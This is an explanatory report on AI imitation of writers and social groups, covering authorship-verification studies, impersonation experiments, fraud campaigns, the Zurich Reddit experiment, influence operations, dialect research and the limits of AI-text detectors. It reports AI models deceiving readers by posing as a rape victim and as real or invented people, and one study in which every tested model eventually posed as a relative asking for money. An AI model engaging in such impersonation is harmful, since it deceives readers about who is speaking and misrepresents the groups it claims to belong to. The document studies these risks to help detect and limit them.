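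Zeng and Nini also used only one source text for each genre, so GPT-4o rewrote the same set of tweets for every target. They did this to keep the content the same, but an unusual source text could have affected all the results for its genre.

### Why the success rates conflict

Other researchers have reported much higher success rates. According to Gupta and Ishihara, Alperin and colleagues (2025) used open models to attack verification systems more strategically, succeeding up to 92% of the time at hiding the real author and up to 78% of the time at impersonation.

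The biggest difference is probably effort. Zeng and Nini, like Gupta and Ishihara, deliberately studied what an unskilled person could do with a chatbot and a few samples, since most criminals presumably prefer easy methods. Their results provide little evidence about what a more skilled and patient attacker could do.

The choice of model matters too. In Gupta and Ishihara's test, the same prompts led to a pass rate of 32.5% for one model and zero for another. The highest pass rate was Gemini's 36%, but the average across all six models and both prompts was about 6%. The choice of verification method also matters, as AdHominem's indecisive results show.

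The probability that a particular disputed email is a forgery also depends on who had access to the account, who had samples of the person's writing and who had something to gain, so none of these numbers is that probability.

Zeng and Nini cite *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), a study of everyday authors, which found that models imitated people better in news articles and emails than in blogs and forums. Similarly, Zeng and Nini found that verification methods were generally least confident about emails and most confident about tweets. A likely reason is that formal writing leaves less room for personal habits. If two managers both write "Please find the report attached", a model can imitate either of them by writing conventionally.

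People could fool authorship software long before chatbots existed. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes a 2009 experiment in which amateurs read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*, then described their own day in his style. Two of the authorship identification methods tested attributed these descriptions to McCarthy half the time. However, his bleak, minimal style is easy to recognize, and the methods were much simpler than today's.

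### Fooling people who know the writer

*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested imitation with human judges rather than distance calculations. The researchers recruited 114 people who knew at least one of 12 volunteers. These participants chatted for three minutes with either a volunteer they knew or a model imitating that volunteer, then judged which it was. Some models received a sample of the volunteer's messages in the prompt. The researchers trained others, small Llama models, on the messages. All the models in the table could also look up details of the volunteer's life.

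| Writer | Share of chats in which the judge thought it was the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5% |
| o1, prompted | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25% |
| Llama 8B, trained on 500 examples | 25% |
| Llama 8B, trained on 4,000 examples | 35% |
| Llama 8B, trained on the full set | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

Training clearly helped. A small model trained on 500 examples did as well as the best prompted model, which was much larger. The prompted models were too polished and too enthusiastic. The trained models sounded more natural but sometimes changed the subject for no reason, and models with access to personal details could bring them up where they didn't belong. This resembles Starbuck's mistake with semicolons, since real people don't mention the same personal detail in every conversation.

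The judges were suspicious enough that they recognized real people as human in only 71% of chats and mistook someone they knew for an AI in the other 29%. Even siblings and good friends had trouble if they rarely texted each other, presumably because they knew how the person spoke but not how they typed.

Questions about current events or the person's location often exposed the models. Questions about current events are probably less useful now, since a model with web search can look up who performed at the Super Bowl, but it would still have trouble saying what the person can see out of the window.

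*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder for the impersonator by letting the judge talk to both candidates at once. First, groups of three friends played without AI. One friend was the judge, another played themselves, and the third impersonated the second. The judges picked the right friend in only 17 of 30 rounds, which is statistically no better than tossing a coin. Those who were wrong still reported an average confidence of 72%.

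The three closest groups had the most extreme results. The judges were always wrong in one and always right in the other two. Ten groups are too few to establish a pattern, but it makes sense that closeness would help both sides, since a best friend knows what to look for and what to imitate.

The researchers then built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a personality test, a short autobiography and an archive of 434,085 messages from more than a decade. His friends and colleagues chose the system over a human friend pretending to be him in 7 of 10 rounds. They chose the real man over the system in 13 of 20. Coin flips would produce splits at least this uneven 34% and 26% of the time, so the study doesn't establish that the system was better than the friends or worse than the real man.

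Imitating oneself can affect other people, even though it is not a misuse. The author had sent only 39% of the messages in the archive. The rest came from friends, relatives and dates. The system used their messages too, although he first removed names and sensitive conversations.

Wellyanto and colleagues cite a similar experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which imitations failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), people rated the authenticity of real debate answers and AI-written imitations. When they saw one answer at a time, they rated the imitations as more authentic by 0.66 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a normal curve, the average imitation seemed more authentic than about three quarters of the real answers. When they saw both answers side by side, the difference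 fell to 0.22 standard deviations.

The imitations were also much more coherent and relevant than the real answers. Real politicians ramble and avoid questions, so readers may have mistaken good answers for genuine ones. A politician's speechwriter would probably be harder to fool, although the results looked similar among readers who knew the speakers well.

People in all these experiments were asked to look for a fake. *Panza* (2024), which tested a personalized email assistant in a similar way, notes that this makes judges more suspicious than they would be of an ordinary email. Debbie's relatives had no reason to wonder whether she was the one writing. The success rates may therefore underestimate how often an imitation would work in everyday email.

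### Training a model on one author's works

The strongest evidence for training comes from literature. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had models and people write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. The human writers had studied creative writing in leading American graduate programs. Readers compared passages in pairs, without knowing who had written them, and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

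The researchers first prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then trained GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means readers favored the AI, and one below 1 means they favored the human.

| Readers | Style, prompted | Style, trained | Quality, prompted | Quality, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 trained writers | 0.16 | 8.16 | 0.13 | 1.87 |
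| 516 general readers | 1.06 | 16.65 | 1.82 | 5.42 |

Training reversed the experts' preference, and they then chose the AI in about 74% of comparisons. The odds ratio of 8.16 is the odds of choosing the AI (0.74/0.26 = 2.85) divided by the odds of choosing the human (0.26/0.74 = 0.35). General readers chose the trained model's style about 80% of the time.

The median cost was $81 per author, which is relevant to the copyright dispute that prompted the study. An AI detector identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-generated but only 3% of the trained ones. Training seems to have removed much of the general AI style that may have made the imitations detectable in Zeng and Nini's tests. Their conclusion that verification methods resist impersonation may therefore not apply to trained models, which they did not test.

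But the readers were comparing two imitations and never had to decide whether a passage was really by Atwood. The result shows that a trained model can beat a skilled human imitator, not that it can pass for the author. Novelists have also published far more text than most people have in their sent email. More text made little difference among these 30 authors, but even the least prolific had published books. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, whose results are a better guide for private individuals, found that more messages did help.

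### Whether fraud needs personal style

The largest recent campaign to steal money by posing as managers hardly imitated anyone's style, though such imitation is an obvious worry. Between August 3 and 5, 2026, Microsoft (2026) detected more than a million emails that claimed to come from chief executives and other senior managers and asked accounts departments to pay an invoice of nearly $50,000.

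The short message from the supposed executive approved "the invoice below" and told the reader to ask if they needed a PDF. Most of the persuasion came from the detailed fake invoice that followed, which had the logo of ServiceNow, a real software company, and from a fake forwarded conversation in which the executive and ServiceNow's president discussed the purchase. The names and company details changed from one target to the next, but the story stayed largely the same.

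Microsoft found signs that the criminals had used AI to build the template, such as long explanatory comments in the emails' code. It couldn't determine how much of the content AI had written. It also didn't say how many companies paid, so the campaign shows what criminals attempt but not how often they succeed.

The mistakes Microsoft lists also have little to do with personal style, and an employee could notice all of them without knowing how the chief executive writes. The sender's address didn't match the displayed name, one subject line contained the misspelling "ACH Parment", and the forwarded emails lacked the usual headers.

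Other attacks follow the same pattern. Microsoft counted about 10.7 million attempts at this kind of fraud in the first quarter of 2026 and described most as low-effort and generic. In the second quarter, it observed an automated campaign that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organizations in under three hours. The campaign averaged fewer than two people per organization, so the criminals are unlikely to have studied how each manager writes.

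The criminals could make money without imitating each executive's style. If only one in 100,000 recipients of the August emails had paid, the criminals would have collected about $500,000. Imitation would require samples of each executive's private emails, and a two-line approval has little room for style anyway. Many accounts clerks have never received a personal email from the chief executive, so they have nothing to compare a fake one with.

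Imitating a person's style is more useful to a scammer when the victim knows the supposed sender and the conversation goes on for a while. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues found that every model they tested would eventually go along with a scenario in which it posed as someone and asked for money. In one example, Claude posed as a son or daughter who had been in a car accident and needed help with the medical bills. A parent might notice if the message didn't sound like their child, although many would be too worried to notice details such as punctuation.

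Copying also matters when someone forges a text to blame its supposed author. Suppose a manager at the insurance company forges an email in which the clerk from the night desk admits to selling customers' data. Colleagues who know her well will read it, and a forensic linguist may too. If the manager used a model that copies as much as Gemini did, the clerk's lawyer could look for the same sentences in her old emails, and finding them might help clear her.

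## Posing as a member of a social group

Posing as an invented person is easier than impersonating a real one, because there is no earlier writing to compare with the new text. The writer only has to sound like a member of a group, such as nurses, farmers or Black voters. This can deceive readers about who is speaking, and it may misrepresent the group.

Text written in the voice of a social group can misrepresent the group or deceive readers, and either harm can occur without the other. A shampoo company that has a model answer its survey as "a Black woman" knows that no Black woman is answering, but it may base its advertising on a caricature. A lobbyist who poses as a nurse may describe night shifts accurately, but he still deceives his readers.

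### Claiming an identity and sounding the part

A writer can state an identity outright or imply it through style. Suppose the lobbyist wants a hospital to close its night clinic. He could post any of these in a local forum:

| Version | Post |
|---|---|
| Neither | "Hardly anyone uses the clinic at night." |
| Stated identity | "As a nurse there, I can tell you that hardly anyone uses the clinic at night." |
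| Style | "Hardly any walk-ins on nights. Just obs till handover." |
| Both | "I'm a nurse there. Hardly any walk-ins on nights. Just obs till handover." |

"Obs" is hospital slang for routine checks on patients. His claim to be a nurse serves as evidence about how busy the clinic is, because a nurse would know. The slang makes that claim easier to believe. Even without the claim, the slang can lead readers to assume he is a nurse, and he will have made no false statement about his job that anyone could quote.

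To separate the two effects, a researcher could randomly assign each reader one version of the post. If the plain post persuades 10% of readers, the post with a stated identity 18%, the post with slang 12% and the post with both 21%, then the stated identity adds 8 percentage points, the slang adds 2, and combining them adds 1 more. The experiment and the influence campaigns described below did not include this comparison, so they are better evidence of what people tried than of which part worked.

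### The University of Zurich experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-generated comments there over several months. The moderators made this public in April 2025.

The accounts in the Reddit experiment posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. The researchers also used a separate model to read users' old posts and guess their age, race, gender, location and politics, so that the comments would appeal to them more. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted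 Secret AI Experiment* shows that the researchers falsely told this model in its instructions that the users had consented.

The researchers claimed in a draft paper that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The version of their system trained on comments that had previously won deltas should have matched the forum's style best, but it was the least successful. This is weak evidence that fitting in mattered less than the argument itself. The draft doesn't show whether the false identities helped, because the researchers did not assign them at random. A delta also records only that someone found an argument convincing at the time, and they may have returned to their old opinion later.

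The researchers argued that telling users about the AI would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They had checked every comment by hand to make sure it was not harmful. The university called the risks minimal and said suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell, worried that the forum's users would stop trusting that they were debating other people. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who asked first. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone who hadn't agreed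 to it.

The researchers may have needed to hide that the comments were AI-generated, since nobody might respond naturally to a comment labeled as AI. But that doesn't justify having the model claim to have survived sexual violence, because it could have argued about the subject without doing so. The invented assault also gave readers false evidence, which makes it more deceptive than the usual Reddit pseudonym, which only withholds a name.

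Before the study, the ethics committee gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. Afterwards, the principal investigator received a formal warning, Reddit announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The committee plans to review such studies more strictly and to consult online communities before the studies begin.

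### Invented Americans

Political operators have used the same kind of disguise with less success. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that likely originated in China. Their operators wrote prompts in Chinese and asked for comments in English and other languages.

The first group posed as Americans from various backgrounds and blamed AI data centers for rising electricity bills. It also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors, who encouraged a former Chinese police officer to talk about America's "dark side". An internal report that the operators uploaded to ChatGPT recommended building personas with believable everyday lives. The second group mostly criticized American tariffs and technology policy. It often asked for a set number of very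 short comments in a colloquial tone.

The invented Americans' posts stayed on one platform, and most drew little or no visible engagement. OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest category of a scale that measures how far an influence operation spreads.

OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it needs data centers and because a related network of accounts had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. The company does acknowledge that worries about electricity prices are legitimate, and some of the fake accounts linked to genuine news stories about them. The posts could therefore be right about electricity bills even though they lied about who was complaining. This can also hurt the people being impersonated, since a real mother who complains about her bill may be dismissed as a foreign bot.

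### Invented journalists

An Iranian operation had much more success by imitating professionals instead of ordinary citizens. OpenAI, which called the operation "Bogus Bylines", described it in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026). The operators invented seven Western journalists, most of them supposedly American, and placed almost 100 articles under their names between July 2025 and October 2026. The articles appeared in roughly a dozen outlets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

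Few of the requests were about sounding like a particular kind of American. Mina (2026) explains in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that the operators gave ChatGPT English drafts and had it compare them with a publication's submission guidelines. They approved its suggested changes and then asked it for an email to the editor. They also had it write a professional biography for one of the journalists. Several of the seven journalists had social media profiles, so an editor who searched for a name might find a biography, earlier articles and accounts that seemed to confirm each other.

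One column reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, through PeaceVoice, an organization that had supplied the paper with articles for years. The publisher found the column thoughtful and did not check the author's identity because he trusted PeaceVoice, which had also been deceived. The London-based Middle East Monitor, which has nearly two million Facebook followers, ran at least 21 of the articles, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026). Many were nuanced, and they were not uniformly hostile to Israel. One criticized an Israeli minister while supporting Israel's security.

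| Operation | Persona or register requested | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| China-linked, data centers | Americans of varied backgrounds, Chinese immigrants | Little or no engagement |
| China-linked, technology and tariffs | Large batches of short, colloquial comments | Little or no engagement |
| Iranian, invented journalists | Polished opinion articles that met each outlet's guidelines | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |

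The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* reports that the company rated the Iranian campaign four out of six for its spread because it had placed material in established media. The rating measures access to audiences. An outlet with two million followers will have fewer readers for any one column, and none of these figures shows how many people changed their minds.

The difference in reach fits a remark that Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, made to Michigan Public (2024) about earlier campaigns. He said that generating text does not solve the main problem, which is putting it in front of people in a way that seems credible. The false journalists reached the newspapers' existing readers, but the anonymous accounts had to find their own audience, and a colloquial tone is of little use to an account without followers.

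AI was not essential to this method either. OpenAI compared the seven journalists to "Alice Donovan", a fictitious journalist whom a Russian campaign used in 2017. Good style mainly removes a warning sign. An editor in Florida might have hesitated over a clumsy column by an American freelance writer, but fluent English is not evidence that the writer exists. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) similarly describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously non-native.

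Inventing a person also requires much less material than imitating one. Mina describes a separate case in which an operator gave Anthropic's Claude about 8,400 posts by an Iranian activist so it could write like him. Inventing the seven journalists required no such archive because they had no friends who could notice a change in their writing.

It is not clear who paid for the articles. According to a Turkish report, Samanyolu Haber's *OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI found signs of a commercial operator working for a fee but could not establish a direct link to Iran's government. The false name also hides who commissioned a column, and readers might judge it differently if they knew a government had commissioned it.

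### How models portray groups

A persona can misrepresent the group it claims to belong to. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this with 3,200 people in the United States, 16 identities and four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models). The identities covered race, gender, age and disability, and some combinations, such as Black women.

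Wang and colleagues asked some participants about their own lives and opinions, and asked others to answer as they imagined a member of a different group would. The researchers instructed the models to speak from the group's perspective. They collected 100 answers of each kind and used six measures to check whether the models sounded more like members of the group or like outsiders imitating them. One measure compared each model answer's embedding with the closest embedding from each set of human answers.

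With four models and six measures, there were 24 comparisons for the question about what life is like for the group, and 48 for two political questions. The table shows how often the models were significantly closer to the outsiders:

| Identity | Life in America | Political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

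Models answering political questions as women or as members of Generation Z also sounded more like outsiders in just over half the comparisons. None of the Black identities was among the most consistently misportrayed. The identity made little difference when models had to judge a message's toxicity or rephrase a message positively.

The errors can be crude. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", which is presumably not the first thing most people with impaired vision would bring up.

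Wang and colleagues attribute this to how identities appear in online text. People rarely state their race or disability before giving an opinion, so a model's training data includes many blind people's opinions with no sign that the writers were blind. When the word "blind" does appear, a sighted person may well have written it. White people seldom mention being White, while other people have more reason to mention their race, which could explain the 23 out of 24.

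If this explanation is right, a name might work better than a label, since names often accompany what people write. Wang and colleagues tried names distinctive of a group, such as "Darnell Pierre" in place of "Black man". The answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants but did not fully match them. The names helped less for White identities. Signing a political post "Darnell Pierre" would still deceive its readers as much as writing "as a Black man" in it.

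### Why the answers are too similar

Members of a social group often disagree with each other, and models posing as them tend to understate that disagreement. In Wang and colleagues' study, all four models gave less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. The two GPT models typically used only three of five possible answer categories in 100 attempts. When the models described life as a non-binary person, they often wrote about other people ignoring their pronouns. One real participant described using both "he" and "they", a detail missing from the models' answers.

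Wang and colleagues blame the way models learn to predict text, which rewards likely words. This seems incomplete. The usual training score, cross-entropy, is

loss = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *q*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is how often an answer *x* really occurs and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives it. Suppose 60% of a group would answer "agree", 30% "disagree" and 10% "not sure". A model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.90. One that exaggerates the majority, with 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, has a loss of 1.21, which is worse. So the score favors a model that reproduces the disagreement, as long as the model knows which group it is writing for and chooses its answers according to those probabilities.

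Training texts often don't show which social groups the writer belongs to. If most texts by women don't reveal whether the writer is Black or White, a model asked to write "as a woman" may produce whatever is most common among women in general. Later training on people's preferences probably narrows the answers further, since a model that gets the best rating for "agree" is unlikely to learn to answer "disagree" 30% of the time. Wang and colleagues also suspect that this kind of training narrows the GPT models' answers.

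Raising GPT-4's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, did not fix the problem. Wang and colleagues found that the model's answers turned into nonsense before they became as varied as people's.

Naming a group can also bring in features unrelated to the task. In one test, GPT-4 replied to a friend's post asking for advice on settling in on a new planet. It began some replies with "Hey girl!" or "Hey sis" when posing as a Black woman, and used "Hey buddy" and "Hey mate" when posing as a White man. If the aim is only to get a range of reactions, other personas can work instead. Wang and colleagues found that personas built from hobbies and habits varied the answers at least as much as those naming a group for every model except one, for which astrological signs and personality types did well.

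Their experiments date from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models. *A Tale of Two Identities* (2025), a Penn State study by Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, found related problems in newer models. It compared 1,512 personas written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek 2.5 with texts by real people. The models emphasized race more and used more culturally coded language, and they wrote elaborate sentences but simpler stories. Many of the stereotypes were flattering, so a company that checks its personas only for insults would miss a model that describes every Black woman as resilient and every Asian man as devoted to his family.

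### Models writing African American English

Imitation of a social group is easier to measure when the group has its own dialect, because linguists know the dialect's rules and can count how often speakers use them. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) compared human texts with texts from three models (Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini). The human texts were 272 interviews with speakers of the dialect and about 110,000 tweets. Each model wrote 1,000 life stories in interview form and a large collection of tweets.

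The table shows how many times each feature appeared in 10,000 sentences of the interviews:

| Feature | Example | People | Gemma | Llama | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | "I ain't doing all that." | 85 | 254 | 159 | 0.7 |
| Multiple negatives | "I don't never have no problems." | 515 | 188 | 231 | 23 |
| Habitual "be" | "He be doing too much." | 30 | 5 | 14 | 11 |
| Completed "done" | "I done lost my wallet." | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 |
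| Two modal verbs | "We might can go up there next Saturday." | 26 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Gemma used "ain't" three times as often as the speakers did and almost never combined "might" with "can", while GPT-4o-mini hardly attempted the dialect. Gemma's output shows the same mistake Jamie Starbuck made with his wife's semicolons. An outsider notices the most conspicuous habit, overuses it, and misses the others.

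But the comparison is not entirely fair, because Dunlap and McCoy didn't mention the dialect in their interview prompts. They told the models to be an African American man or woman from a particular city and to speak naturally. Many Black Americans would tell their life story in Standard English, so a model that did the same was not necessarily wrong. For the tweets, the prompts named the dialect, and Gemma came much closer to human usage. It used habitual "be" 36 times in 10,000 sentences, compared with 44 for people, and completed "done" about as often as they did. Llama still used habitual "be" only 4 times.

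The counts for rare features are also uncertain. In a small test, the programs that detected these features were right about at least 96% of sentences. But if a feature occurs in 30 of 10,000 sentences, a program that is 99% accurate would misclassify about 100. Large gaps, such as 515 against 23 for multiple negatives, are therefore more convincing than small ones.

The stories' grammar was inaccurate, and their content was unflattering. Dunlap and McCoy read ten interviews by each model and often found single-parent homes, poverty, violence and an "escape" through basketball or the military. In one of Gemma's stories, the father "wasn't always around". The models also wrote about pride in Black history and mentoring young people. Within each set, though, the stories were very similar and repeated many of the same phrases.

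Any one of these stories could be true of somebody, but telling it repeatedly misrepresents Black Americans by implying that they all had the same childhood. An automatic test of emotional tone would not detect this, because the models' sentences were on average slightly more positive than people's, and GPT-4o-mini's were clearly more positive.

The tweets contained few such stereotypes. The researchers asked for the dialect in the tweets and for a Black person's life story in the interviews, so stating the identity may produce more stereotypes than asking for the dialect. But a tweet also has little room to describe a childhood, so a fairer test would ask for life stories with the identity alone, the dialect alone, and both.

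### Correcting the dialect without being asked

Speakers of the dialect have the opposite problem when a model rewrites their words in Standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports results for six open models with 14 to 70 billion weights. In one example, the models had to choose a continuation for a tweet that begins "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room", although the second fits the beginning better.

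The researchers had Gemini translate 17,495 tweets into Standard English and kept the 17,479 that it translated successfully. They could then give a model the beginning of a tweet and compare the probabilities of the two endings:

*b* = log *P*(dialect ending | dialect beginning) − log *P*(standard ending | dialect beginning)

If a model gives the dialect ending a probability of 0.002 and the standard ending 0.008, *b* is log 0.25, or about −1.4. A negative score means the model is more likely to switch from dialect to the standard variety halfway through than to continue in dialect. All six models preferred standard endings even when the beginning was in dialect. Multiple negatives, as in "ain't nobody", had the strongest effect.

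Part of the preference may come from spelling. Writers spell "Imma" in several ways, and a model divides its probability among them, while "I'm going to" has one usual spelling. Spelling explains the multiple-choice results less easily, because there the prompt gives both endings and the model picks one.

The models also changed their labels of positive, negative or neutral feeling for 15% to 53% of the tweets, depending on the model, after Gemini translated them. Some translations may have changed the feeling slightly, but three native speakers checked 2,000 examples and mostly agreed that the meaning was the same. A company could give low priority to an angry complaint that a model labels neutral, and such writers already receive lower ratings for professional tone.

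To reduce the preference, the researchers steered the models' activations at four layers, using a direction calculated from the tweets and their translations. This shifted the models toward matching the user's variety about twice as much as the best alternative did, a better result than simple steering vectors usually achieve against prompting. But the models were choosing between short endings, so the test doesn't show that a steered model can write a whole letter that sounds natural.

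### Serving speakers or mimicking them

The case for teaching models African American English is strong. More than 30 million people speak it, and a speaker who asks a model to fix a spelling mistake has not asked it to change their dialect. The research on silent correction cites earlier studies in which Black users found unrequested changes to their dialect hurtful and wanted to choose when a model used it.

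A direction in a model's activations that keeps a Black student's essay in her own voice would also help an impostor write as a Black voter. Better dialect grammar and fewer stereotypes reduce the misrepresentation, but they also make the deception harder to notice. Keeping models bad at the dialect would be a poor solution because it would inconvenience millions of honest users and only slightly hinder a propagandist, who can still write "as a Black man" in Standard English.

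Whether a use is service or mimicry depends mostly on who chose the variety and whom readers will take to be the speaker:

| Use | Deceives readers about the speaker | May misrepresent the group |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker has a model fix her typos and keep her dialect | No | Very little, since she can reject changes |
| A clinic has speakers check a leaflet that a model wrote in the dialect | No, if the clinic signs it | Somewhat |
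| A novelist has a model draft a Black character's dialogue | No, readers know it is fiction | Yes |
| A chatbot adopts the dialect because it guesses that the user is Black | Possibly | Yes |
| A campaign invents Black voters to post comments | Yes | Yes |

The chatbot is the hardest of these cases to judge. Suppose a customer writes to an American insurer in African American English. A reply in the same variety might seem friendly, and it would avoid treating Standard English as the norm, which is part of what speakers object to. But the model would have to infer who she is from a few features, and plenty of White Americans say "ain't" too. If it infers her race and changes its style to win her over, that is uncomfortably close to what the Zurich researchers did with their profiles. She may well feel mocked if the reply opens with "Hey sis" and uses "ain't" three times too often.

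A sensible default is for the model to understand the customer's message fully, answer in the company's usual register, and change register if she asks. When it edits her own letter, it should leave her grammar alone unless she wants it changed. It should not claim in either case to be Black or to have grown up in a particular place.

The clinic should ask more than one speaker about the leaflet. In the study of silent correction, the three native speakers all agreed on whether a tweet sounded natural for 87% of the original tweets and 80% of those that Gemini had translated into Standard English and back. The speakers came from different parts of the country, and a phrase that sounds right in Oakland may sound odd in Philadelphia.

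## Detecting and limiting misuse

People who deal with a suspicious text need to know different things about it. A court may have to decide who wrote a threatening letter, whereas an accounts clerk only needs to know whether her manager approved an invoice. She can find out by phoning the manager, without analyzing the text.

### Examiners: how much a match in style proves

Suppose someone at the insurance company sends the clerk on the night desk a threatening letter. A forensic linguist compares it with emails by one of her colleagues, Martin, and finds that the styles are similar. The usual way to express the strength of this evidence is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the evidence fits one explanation than another:

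*LR* = *P*(*E* | Martin wrote it) / *P*(*E* | someone else wrote it)

*E* is the evidence, here a certain degree of similarity, and the vertical bar means "if". If 50% of Martin's own letters would be this similar to his emails, and 0.5% of letters by other employees would be, the ratio is 100. A ratio of 1 means the evidence fits both explanations equally well, and a ratio below 1 means it fits another writer better.

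A ratio of 100 does not mean that Martin is 99% likely to be guilty. That depends on how likely he was to be the writer before anyone looked at the style:

odds afterward = *LR* × odds beforehand

If 1,001 employees could have sent the letter and nothing else points to Martin, the odds that he sent it are 1 to 1,000 before considering the style evidence. That evidence multiplies the odds by 100, which makes them 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. The probability is still low because about five of the other 1,000 employees would match the letter equally well by chance.

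Other evidence can greatly change the answer. If the letter mentions a meeting that only Martin and nine others attended, the odds beforehand that he wrote it are 1 to 9. The same ratio then gives odds of 100 to 9, or about 92%. An examiner should therefore report the ratio and leave the odds beforehand to the court, which hears the rest of the evidence.

Most authorship software produces a similarity score instead of a ratio. Zeng and Nini converted the scores with logistic regression, which in its simplest form is

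log₁₀ *LR* = *a* + *b* · *s*

where *s* is the score, and *a* and *b* come from comparisons whose correct answers are already known. With *a* = −4 and *b* = 8, a score of 0.75 becomes a ratio of 100, a score of 0.5 becomes 1, and a score of 0.25 becomes 1/100. An examiner who runs two methods and gets 100 from each can't multiply them to get 10,000, because both may be responding to the same habit.

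The examiner also needs enough text. Zeng and Nini used 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of known writing and 500 of disputed writing for each Twitter user. A two-line threat is far shorter. The known samples should be the same kind of writing as the disputed text and from about the same time, and the examiner has to be sure who wrote them. Being sure of the author has become harder, since a writing assistant may have written most of an email sent from Martin's account.

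AI editing can mislead an examiner in both directions. If Martin had a model polish the letter, a low ratio doesn't clear him. If he and the real culprit use the same assistant, the assistant may make their texts match.

Deliberate imitation changes the comparison. Suppose a model trained on Martin's emails would produce this degree of similarity 40% of the time. The ratio against the explanation that somebody used such a model to frame him is then only 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, so the style is almost no help to the court in deciding between the two explanations.

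An examiner who suspects that AI was used to write a letter should calibrate the detection method on texts that have been edited in similar ways, and call the result inconclusive if that isn't possible. Earlier drafts and login records may be better evidence than the finished letter.

### Platforms: AI-text detectors and their mistakes

Linguists can't check every post on a forum that gets a million a day. Many organizations therefore use AI-text detectors, which are classifiers that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Some measure how predictable the words are, and others are trained to detect phrases typical of models. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "quietly", which AI models use surprisingly often.

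People who write in a second language often use common words and simple sentences, which can make their writing predictable. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, a 2023 paper by Weixin Liang and colleagues, tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled 61% of these essays as AI-generated, compared with about 5% of essays by American eighth graders. All seven detectors mislabeled 18 of the 91 essays, so a second detector can't be relied on to correct the first.

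Some newer detectors are much better. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared three commercial detectors and an open one in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). The best, Pangram, was the only one that could keep false accusations to 0.5% or less without missing much more AI text. But a low average rate of false accusations doesn't guarantee a low rate for second-language writers, and both studies are older than the leading models of late 2026. A platform therefore needs to measure error rates on its own users' writing, separately for second-language writers.

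Even a small error rate can produce many false accusations when people write most of the posts. Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts are AI-generated, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the human posts. It flags 180 AI posts and 98 human ones, so people wrote more than a third of the flagged posts. If it wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the human posts, that share would still be about a fifth.

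Detectors can also miss the most convincing imitations, such as those by models trained on one author's books. In *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025) explain that training on one person's writing necessarily moves a model away from its usual statistical patterns, and that many emails and tweets are too short to analyze statistically.

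Correctly detecting that a model was used to write a post may not show whether the poster is deceiving anyone. A nurse might have a model tidy up her post about the night clinic, while a lobbyist might type his own post and falsely claim to be a nurse. To find out whether accounts are deceiving people about who is behind them, a platform should look at what the accounts do.

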